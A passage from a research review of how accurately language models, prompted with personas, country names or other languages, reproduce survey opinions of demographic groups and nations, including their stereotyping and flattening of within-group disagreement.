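| Group | Real difference | Change in base models | Change in post-trained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
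| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

Post-trained models exaggerated how much Black raters differed from the average, and they portrayed women as far more easily offended than average, although the real difference was close to zero. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that naming a group tends to bring out a stereotype of it.

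The base models' improvement also came partly from a drop in their ratings when the prompt named almost any group. With no group named, they rated comments as more offensive than people did, so the drop brought them closer to people's ratings. But the table also shows some knowledge of the groups. Black raters' average was 0.070 higher than white raters', and the corresponding gap was 0.075 in the base models and 0.106 in the post-trained ones.

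That accuracy did not extend to the same groups' judgements of politeness. Black raters found emails slightly more polite than white raters did, but both kinds of model predicted the reverse.

Larger models matched human ratings better in general, but naming a group improved their match no more than it did for smaller models. The correlation between a model's size and this improvement was 0.016. This qualifies *SimBench*'s finding that scores rise with size, because a larger model may score higher for every group by understanding the question better, even if it knows no more about how the groups differ.

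### Demographic labels compared with earlier opinions

A prompt can list a person's stated beliefs instead of describing their demographics. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using data from Debate.org, a website where people took sides in debates. Nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted whether each of 5,775 users would agree with a statement. The prompt contained no information about the user, a demographic profile, the user's earlier stances, or both the profile and the stances. Users had about 16 earlier stances on average, and the researchers removed any that were too similar to the statement in question.

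The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies agreement and disagreement. The average scores were:

| Information about the user | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographic profile | 56.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

Profiles and earlier stances were about equally useful overall, and combining them added little, which suggests they contain much of the same information. Even the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached only 63.5 when given both.

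The profile provided most of the improvement for politics and religion, while earlier stances helped more for sports, entertainment and cars, probably because tastes in these areas have less to do with a person's social group.

But the profiles in this study included users' own descriptions of their political and religious views, such as "Libertarian" or "Agnostic". The label "Agnostic" already reveals a good deal about whether someone believes in God. As with GPT-3 and party, the result for politics and religion is therefore not evidence that age, income or education would be enough to predict those views.

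### What the newest models know about group differences

The strongest evidence about current models comes from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 GPT and Claude models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 family and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on 246 questions from weekly American polls by The Economist and YouGov. The polls took place in October and early November 2026, after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised the results. Memorisation is a problem with older surveys. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 did several times better on the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, than on any of the six other survey programmes in the study.

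The models predicted the answers of 20 groups defined by demographics, party, ideology or vote in 2024. Bang and colleagues expressed accuracy as the number of randomly chosen group members a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. A model is worth

$$r=\frac{V}{G}$$

respondents, where $G$ is the model's average squared error and $V$ is the average squared error from using one random person's answer. The last column of the table converts this into a typical error for a question on which a group splits 60 to 40.

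| Prediction for a group | Worth in respondents | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest of the 11 models, unaided | 6 | 20 points |
| The whole population's real answers | 15 | 13 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, unaided | 27 | 9 points |
| Real overall answers plus Claude Fable 5.2's predicted group difference | 116 | 5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, given the real overall answers | 163 | 4 points |

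The second row is a baseline that uses the overall answers for every group. Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on average, but not for groups whose views are close to everyone else's. For men and women, the baseline was as informative as 179 respondents, while the best unaided model was only as informative as 34.

The fourth row reports a more direct test of how well the model predicts group differences. The researchers asked the model to predict the answers of both the group and the whole population, subtracted the population prediction from the group prediction, and added the result to the population's real answers. If the model predicts that 60 per cent of Americans and 75 per cent of Democrats support a policy, but the real national figure is 50 per cent, the corrected prediction for Democrats is 65 per cent. This correction removes the error if the model overestimates support by the same amount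 in every group.

The correction raised the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's predictions from 27 respondents to 116, which means that much of its error was about the country as a whole and that it estimated the differences between groups considerably better. The model did better still when its prompt included the real overall answers, and it then predicted the answers of every kind of group better than the overall answers did. The large improvement could not have come from the poll data alone, because a statistical model that learned from the question wording and real survey answers, without a language model's predictions, was worth only 22 respondents. In a repeat with two later polls, all 11 language models beat the overall answers once they had access to those answers.

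This result is much better than the one da Silva and colleagues obtained in their comparison with the World Values Survey, where the models reproduced little of the pattern of differences between groups. Their groups combined traits such as age, sex and education. Bang and colleagues' groups included Republicans, conservatives and people who had voted for a particular candidate, and those labels predict a person's answers to political questions much better. Some of the newer models' success may therefore come from the same political cues that helped GPT-3, but the newer models also improved on other kinds of group, so these cues do not explain all of it.

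*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found a smaller advantage. It tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could predict if a group was above or below the national figure. Across 382 differences, the models were right 79 to 83 per cent of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model that used demographics.

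Bang and colleagues asked the large models to state percentages, so their results measure the models' knowledge of groups rather than their ability to answer as a member of one. They also tried simulating 16 people and combining the answers, but this did not consistently improve on the stated percentages.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) tested a recent large model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by having it answer 30 times as each of 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey. Its average answers were moderately close to the real ones, but its answers varied too little. The American studies that compared answers with and without a persona used smaller or older models, so they cannot show whether the newest models would be better at answering as, for example, a Democrat or a retired widow.

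## How well models reproduce the views of countries and language communities

A user can ask a model for a national point of view by naming the country, as in "How would someone from Turkey answer?", or by writing the question in Turkish without naming any country. Either could work, because a model learns both from text about Turkey and from text in Turkish. But many countries share Arabic, Spanish or English, so a question in Spanish doesn't specify whether the model should answer for Mexico or Argentina. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which compared five models with 107 countries and territories, adds that many people have to work in English but want to express their own culture's values. Besides writing prompts, which anyone can do, developers can train a model on survey answers or alter its activations, the numbers it computes internally.

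### GlobalOpinionQA

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of prompt on one of Anthropic's post-trained models. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the answers people gave in many countries. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of the questions, and the World Values Survey the rest. The researchers compared the probability the model gave each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose it.

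When the prompt named no country, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and most of the people whose feedback shaped it were North Americans.

The model's answers could differ widely even from those of the countries they most resembled. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy, but the model gave that answer a probability of about 1 per cent.

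In tests with six countries, naming a country in the prompt generally made the model's answers most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect. Answers to the questions in Russian were still closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

The two methods could produce opposite answers. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, the model answered that the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests, as did 57 per cent of Turkish respondents. When asked the same question in Turkish, its answer supported the right to make such calls.

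### One question in two countries

A model should give different answers for two countries only where their people differ. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the percentages of people in countries A and B who choose an answer, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the model's percentages. The share of the real gap that the model reproduces is

$$s=\frac{m_B-m_A}{h_B-h_A}$$

A share of 1 means the model gets the size of the gap right, and 0 means it gives the same answer for both countries. A share above 1 means it exaggerates the gap, and a share below 0 means it puts the countries in the wrong order.

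GlobalOpinionQA includes a question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. These are the percentages for "morally unacceptable":

| Source of the answer | Morally unacceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Americans | about 31% |
| Russians | about 31% |
| Model, no country named | 0.8% |
| Model, asked how a Russian would answer | 73.9% |

The model's default answer can roughly stand in for its American one, since its defaults were among the closest to American opinion. On that basis, the model shows a 73-point gap between the two countries, while the real gap is close to zero. The model's gap therefore can't be meaningfully expressed as a share of the real one. Naming Russia also made this figure less accurate for Russians. It was 30 points too low without the country and 43 points too high with it.

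The model justified its answer by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 per cent, although 42 per cent of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned superficial associations between countries and values because it was trained on little text about each country.

Later models have produced cruder stereotypes. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to respond as a Dutch person to a question about an ideal job. The model's answer was running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Meta's Llama 3.1, responding as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

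### How much of the real variation recent models reproduce

On everyday norms, models tend to underestimate differences between societies rather than invent them. The Global Study of Everyday Norms asked more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, most of them students, to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predict each society's average rating for all 150 combinations.

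The models made the societies look too similar. The spread of their predictions across societies was only 43 to 49 per cent of the real spread. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so a general tendency to give cautious ratings does not explain the result. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern on six cultural dimensions, with the simulated countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale.

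The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter. The correlation between predicted and real ratings across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Multiplying each model's correlation by the share of the real spread it reproduced gives a rough estimate that the models capture 10 to 16 per cent of a typical difference between societies in the right direction, or up to about 20 per cent after correcting for sampling noise. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

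The predictions were much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, so a model would have fewer chances to learn where people mind someone reading a newspaper.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found a similar pattern on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested four prompts in seven languages and 13 countries, all written in the local language. One was only a translation of the question. The others added that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to the real answers, compared with its default answer in English.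 Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the prompt made the match worse.

| Model | Translation only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

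Asking GPT-5.4 to predict someone's answer removed about a fifth of its error, which started at a distance of 0.343. Some error was unavoidable because the model picked a single option and people in a country disagree. As with American groups, asking the model to predict a group's answer mostly worked better than asking it to answer as a member.

The gains were largest on religion, with smaller gains on subjects such as gender roles and work. Trust in institutions was much harder to reproduce. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how trusting Indians are and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report.

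A model can get a good overall score without much knowledge of individual countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) compared models with the World Values Survey on 19 moral issues in 55 countries and with Pew data on eight issues in 39 countries. For most models, the study measured whether a sentence such as "In Japan, divorce is always justifiable" was more probable than the same sentence with "never justifiable".

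Google's Gemma-2-9B had correlations of 0.44 with the World Values Survey and 0.57 with Pew, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had correlations close to zero with both. But these correlations combine differences between countries with differences between issues. If people almost everywhere judge political violence more harshly than divorce, a model that reproduces only that pattern can still get a respectable correlation. Llama's near-zero result is also weak evidence that it lacks information about these values, because the result depends on the probabilities of particular phrases.

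### What writing in another language changes

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Telling a model to answer as a person of a given nationality improved the match with real answers more than translating the question did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English.

Other researchers have found benefits from changing the prompt's language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that this can significantly improve the match with the corresponding country. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in local languages, with the society still named in the prompt. The average correlation rose modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12, but the societies still looked too similar.

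Some of this benefit could come from the translations. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed that the World Values Survey's question about "having casual sex" is more specific in some languages. The German version refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside a formal marital relationship. Egyptian respondents therefore answered a different question from the one in an English prompt, and an Arabic prompt could bring a model closer to their answers just by using the same question.

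To separate the effects of language and nationality, Eriksson and colleagues asked four models about four societies in each of four languages. Prompts in languages other than English made the models' predictions differ more between societies. In two models, but not the other two, this extra variation followed the real differences more closely than the English predictions did. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were an especially good pair to compare because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the real difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

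Models can distinguish less between Arab countries in Arabic than in English. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models answered questions on behalf of 14 Arabic-speaking countries. They gave the same answer for all 14 on 46.5 per cent of questions in English and 66.5 per cent in Arabic. Using Arabic seems to have led the models to partly replace national viewpoints with a general Arab one.

Translation can't explain every failure, however. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. One of their datasets had separate judgements from speakers of each language, so the researchers did not need to translate anything. This is how well the models' verdicts matched those judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1:

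| Language | Match |
| --- | --- |
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Each language has its own set of human judges, so some of the gap could reflect how predictable their verdicts were. But the scores should not fall this far if using a language reliably led a model to reproduce its speakers' moral views.

Models' explanations for their verdicts varied less. Farid and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning of Qwen-3.5-27B, the best performer. Weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was most common. A model's stated reasons do not reliably show how it reached a verdict, but these results give little sign of a separate moral outlook for each language.

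### Describing values instead of naming a country

A prompt can also describe what people in a country value. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, started with ten items from the World Values Survey about matters such as the importance of God, trust in other people and respect for authority. Political scientists use these items to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, where one dimension runs from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

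The researchers sampled real respondents from a country, turned each person's answers to ten questions into a written description, and had a model answer other survey questions as that person. They then averaged the model's probabilities over all the people. They tested 12 models on ten countries, including nine chosen for their positions at the edges of the map.

Describing a person's values to the model gave more accurate national averages than naming a country or describing the person's demographics, for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for countries that training data tends to under-represent, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality helped demographic descriptions a lot but value descriptions only a little.

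This result fits the shared-dimensions account, in which a model needs only a group's position on a few scales. But the researchers supplied both the scales and the positions, so the result doesn't show that a model stores either. Some of the predictions were also easy, such as predicting how often people attend religious services from their views on the importance of God.

The same value had different implications in different countries. Abels and colleagues estimated how much each of ten items contributed to the predictions, and all ten helped on average across the countries. But one item, which measures whether people put free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices, improved predictions for Japan and Sweden and worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

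### Whether answer order and format produce the results

Critics argue that apparent cultural alignment may result from how researchers ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries compared, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Listing "very important" last instead of first could therefore make a model seem to move from one country's views to another's.

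The choice of options can matter just as much. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues likewise found that it favoured some countries when it had to express a preference, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

They also found that naming a country did not make the models resemble its people. The average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries, and still 1.94 times that distance when a program had optimised the prompts. Some of this distance may come from comparing a model's single answers with averages over thousands of people, because such averages tend to lie close together.

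Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, raised a similar objection using the Inglehart–Welzel map. They asked 12 models to answer as a human being, without naming a country, and varied the wording and tone of the prompt. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, answers varied more within one model than between models. Changing the tone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between real countries.

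Yet when the tone was neutral, every model that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in the self-expression half. The models therefore still leaned Western overall, although the exact position of any one model meant little. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared six prompt templates and also found that wording affected the results, but apparently less than whether the simulated populations had one culture or several.

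Comparing countries under the same format is the best reply to the objection. If putting "very important" last raises the model's answer equally for Ghana and Sweden, the difference between them stays the same. Eriksson and colleagues compared societies this way and repeated their test with a different question and a different scale. All four models underestimated the differences between societies under all three prompts. Such comparisons don't help when a format affects countries unequally, so researchers still have to try several formats. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their results do not make cultural tests fundamentally invalid.

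### Which countries and languages models represent worst

Models tend to make larger errors for poorer countries. In Eriksson and colleagues' test, errors fell as a society's score on the Human Development Index rose, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77. The index combines income, education and life expectancy. In Abels and colleagues' comparison, the usual prompts worked fairly well for the United Kingdom and much worse for under-represented countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on six countries and found that the models matched the United States best, whether or not the prompt named a country. Among the six languages in *One Model, Many Morals*, Hindi and Arabic had the worst results.

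Wedgwood and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Naming the country helped most for places such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. But their score measures improvement over the model's default answer. If that default already resembles Western opinion, the model has little room to improve for Britain, while a shift towards religious answers brings it much closer to Jordanian opinion. For the three Western countries, Qwen's predictions were slightly worse than its default answers.

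The evidence that a shortage of training text explains the poor results is indirect. People in more developed societies tended to have less unusual norms and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and both tendencies made their ratings easier to predict. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these tendencies, most of the link between development and prediction accuracy disappeared, and in some cases all of it did.

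The amount of text in a language also does not predict which countries a model resembles. The ten models in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study leaned towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, regardless of where their developers were based. A count of text would hardly put the Netherlands ahead of China and Russia, which were also in the study. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on social tolerance, so a country could match them well simply because its people answer similarly.

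Models built for one language have not solved the problem either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais-2-8B, an Arabic-focused model, on Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. When asked to predict how people there would answer, Jais moved 0.022 further from the real answers, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer. Jais has only 8 billion parameters, and its small size may have outweighed any advantage from training on more Arabic text.

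## What imitation loses: disagreement within groups and links between opinions

Most of the comparisons so far scored one question at a time, and some scored only the average answer. A simulated group can do well on such tests even if its members agree with one another far more than real people do. It can also match the real group on each question even if its members combine answers in ways that real people rarely do.

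Suppose a survey and a simulation both find that half of a country supports a carbon tax and half supports stricter gun laws:

| Population | Both policies | Only the carbon tax | Only the gun laws | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Simulation | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

The simulation scores perfectly on any measure that takes the questions one at a time. But the correlation between support for a carbon tax and support for the gun laws is 0.2 among the real people and 0.8 in the simulation. A campaigner looking for people who want the tax and oppose the gun laws would therefore find only a quarter as many in the simulation as there really are.

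### How tightly simulated opinions hang together

With dozens of questions there are too many correlations to inspect one by one, so researchers summarise them. A common method is to look for the weighted combination of answers that varies most from person to person, known as the first principal component. In a political survey it often resembles a left–right scale. The method then finds the combination that varies most among those unrelated to the first, and so on, until there are as many components as questions. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$ and there are $J$ questions, all put on the same scale, two useful summaries are

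$$\text{first component's share}=\frac{\lambda_1}{J},\qquad \text{effective dimensionality}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

Effective dimensionality equals $J$ if all the questions are unrelated and 1 if a single scale accounts for every answer. For two questions with a positive correlation $r$, the components' variances are $1+r$ and $1-r$. In the example, the first component therefore accounts for 60 per cent of the variance for the real people and 90 per cent for the simulation. The effective dimensionality is 1.92 for the real people and 1.22 for the simulation.

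Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes, using personas built from demographic traits. They measured the share of variation captured by the first principal component, and "effective dependence", which is calculated from the determinant of the correlation matrix. That determinant is 1 when no two answers are correlated and 0 when some answers completely determine another. Across the models, simulated opinions were substantially more tightly linked than real ones. The models overstated the main dimension of American opinion and missed much of the finer structure. The personas' traits also accounted for much more of the linkage in the models than among people, since controlling for them weakened the links far more in the models.

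Other studies indicate the size of the effect. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the first component typically accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in language models' answers to a questionnaire, compared with 28 per cent in the answers of 263 people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey from 28 countries. On 15 questions about subjects such as trust, immigration and religion, the effective dimensionality was 9.67 for real people's answers, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's.

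Newer models are not necessarily better. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans. The table shows results for a survey on climate, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each number is the model's value divided by the real respondents' value, so 1 means a perfect match.

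| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold consistent ideologies. The simulated Americans answered as if nearly all of them held consistent ideologies. GPT-6.1 Sol showed this pattern most strongly, but it answered all of a respondent's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another.

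### Why the links are too strong

The correlations are surprising, because many of these simulations should make opinions too loosely linked. Let $X$ and $Y$ be a person's answers to two questions and $B$ the background in the prompt. The link between the answers, measured by their covariance, has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y\mid B)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[X\mid B],\,E[Y\mid B]\big)$$

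Part of the link between two opinions comes from people who share a background but think differently, such as two retired Democratic teachers, one of whom distrusts all government. The rest comes from differences between backgrounds. Suchecki and Florès asked each question in a separate request, so the model had no record of its earlier answers, and the part from people who share a background was zero. A faithful simulation would then have shown weaker links than the survey. Bang, Kim and Min checked something similar with a simple program that drew each answer at random from the real answers of the respondent's party. Its correlations between unrelated issues were about half the real ones.

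Language models overshoot because the persona has far too much influence on each answer. The European personas contained 31 facts, including 21 of the person's own statements about their values. These facts explained 19 per cent of the variance in real people's answers, but 70 per cent in Gemini's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. Some of the difference is because people answer surveys carelessly or change their minds. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that for such noise to explain the whole gap with GPT-5-mini, it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

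The models also relied on whichever fact about the person was closest in meaning to the question. On a question about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the person cared about nature accounted for 62 per cent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25 per cent among real people, for whom country mattered more. If a model uses the same few values to answer many questions, its answers to those questions will be correlated.

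Researchers have tried to weaken the links between a persona's opinions by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more frequent. They have also tried telling models that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story to each persona. Bang, Kim and Min found that these methods work mainly by making answers more random. When the same people took a survey twice, ten days apart, they switched sides on 8.1 per cent of questions. With these methods, Qwen's personas switched on 15 to 18 per cent. When the researchers made the personas' answers as stable as people's, the correlations became too strong again.

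Giving each simulated person lasting quirks, drawn at random, worked better. A person might be more conservative than their party on climate but more liberal on banks, for example. Among simulations with equally stable answers, this method gave the most realistic correlations on all three surveys for both open models. Adding hobbies and daily routines instead did not help. The quirks did not reliably help GPT-6.1 Sol, which applied each one to every question on the topic.

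### Prompting compared with training on a group's own writing

Another way to represent a group is to train a model on what its members write. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared this with persona prompts, using Microsoft's small Phi-3 model for both. The trained version, OpinionGPT, has a separate add-on for each group, trained on Reddit forums where the group's members answer questions. The researchers simulated ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

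Question by question, OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. It often exaggerated how much a group's members disagreed, while persona prompts greatly understated it. To examine the links, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to each question and correlated every pair of questions across the groups. This shows, for example, whether groups that are more religious than others also trust the government more. The table shows how strongly the resulting pattern correlated with the real one:

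| Source | Between questions | Between topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One random half of the real survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT matched groups' answers better than persona prompting did but matched the links between opinions less well, and neither method matched the links well. The researchers suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained add-ons diverge from one another, while persona prompts all use one shared model. The evidence comes from a single small model. It also covers only ten groups, some of which overlap, so it reveals little about how opinions combine within individuals.

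### Outsiders' pictures and flattened groups

A model can also be wrong about what members of a group would say about themselves. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers used six measures to test which set of answers the models' replies resembled more.

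Researchers asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, what it is like to be a member of various groups in America. The replies were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of group members than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On political questions, the same was true in more than half of the comparisons for women, Generation Z, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but not for white people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase something positively.

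When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 began one reply by explaining that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. This is an outsider's picture of blind people, who have opinions on immigration that have nothing to do with eyesight. *A Tale of Two Identities* found a similar problem with race when it compared 1,512 model-written personas with people's own responses. The models emphasized racial markers far more than the people did.

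Wang and colleagues also found that the models' replies were less varied than people's for almost every group and measure. When they sorted the replies into five categories, 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. The human participants described more varied experiences, and one used both "he" and "they".

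### Intersecting identities in American climate opinion

Flattening can hide differences between subgroups as well as between individuals. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models the profiles of 978 people from a national survey and asked the models 20 questions about climate change. The models' answers had 28 per cent less variance than the people's. The models tended to overestimate concern in groups that were not very worried and underestimate it in groups that were.

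In the survey, white and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same group, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models predicted that women would be more concerned in all three groups. They seem to have applied one rule about gender to everyone. Checking only women's answers, or only Black people's answers, would have missed the error. But the reversal among Black respondents was small and the survey included only 105 of them, so the finding needs confirmation in a larger sample.

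The direction of other errors depended on the model. For example, Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' concern about climate change, and GPT-5 underestimated it. The European study also found errors in both directions. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, including trust in others and obedience, but they hardly varied on interest in politics. A fifth of real respondents said they were "not at all interested", compared with one in a thousand simulated respondents.

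### Three possible causes

Kim and colleagues say that they cannot determine what causes these errors. Other studies come closer by changing one thing at a time.

Models may misrepresent a group partly because their training text often describes it from outside. Writers seldom state their own race or disability, so a phrase such as "a blind person" may appear more often in text about blind people than in text by them. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", since names often accompany a person's own writing. For most models, this made the replies for Black men and women more like those of real members of the group. Only the prompt had changed, so the label must have caused some of the distortion. But a name is also a subtler cue than a label, so the replies could equally have improved because the models put less emphasis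 on the group identity.

The same researchers argue that prediction training causes flattening too, because it rewards the likeliest text. This is less convincing. If 60 per cent of a group's writing favours a policy, a model that gives "favours" a probability $q$ has an average training score of

$$0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)$$

This is highest at $q=0.6$, not at $q=1$. Prediction training therefore rewards a model for reproducing disagreement in the text, but it cannot teach the model views that the text leaves out.

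*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested whether post-training narrows a model's answers by comparing Llama 3.1 70B with its post-trained Tulu 3 versions, using World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. The base model's answers had 1.22 times the spread of real ones. After the first stage of post-training, which used example answers, the spread was 0.59 times that of real answers, while accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point. Later stages hardly changed the spread.

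Ziaei then trained one of these models on survey answers. It became the most accurate in the study, but its spread fell further, to 0.50 overall and 0.11 for Nigeria. Improving accuracy can reduce spread because a model is right most often when it always predicts the most common answer. If 60 per cent of a group says yes, a model that always predicts "yes" is right 60 per cent of the time, while one that matches the group exactly by predicting "yes" 60 per cent of the time is right only 52 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the trained model's spread, so the low spread was not caused only by how the program picked answers.

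Post-training also seems to cause much of the exaggeration of differences between groups. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews, the base models understated the gaps between groups, but the post-trained versions made them about twice as large as they really are. The base models also better reproduced which groups are close together and which are far apart. Part of the difference between base and post-trained models could come from the prompts, because the base models continued an interview and the post-trained models followed an instruction.

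The effect of making one trait salient can be tested by changing the prompt while keeping the same model. Williams and colleagues found that Phi-3's answers varied less when the prompt included a persona than when it named no group. In the climate study, models given only a person's gender overestimated women's concern relative to men's. When the prompt also gave race, this error reversed and became much smaller.

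However, a longer description does not remove the problem. Suchecki and Florès deleted the three most influential facts for each question from GPT-5-mini's personas. About half of the persona's effect disappeared, and the model then relied on a few of the remaining facts. The tendency to rely on a few facts therefore comes from the model as well as the prompt.

The before-and-after comparisons make post-training the best-supported cause of the lost disagreement within groups. The evidence that outsiders' descriptions of groups cause this loss is weaker, because none of the four models in the test of those descriptions was a base model.

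### When averages are enough

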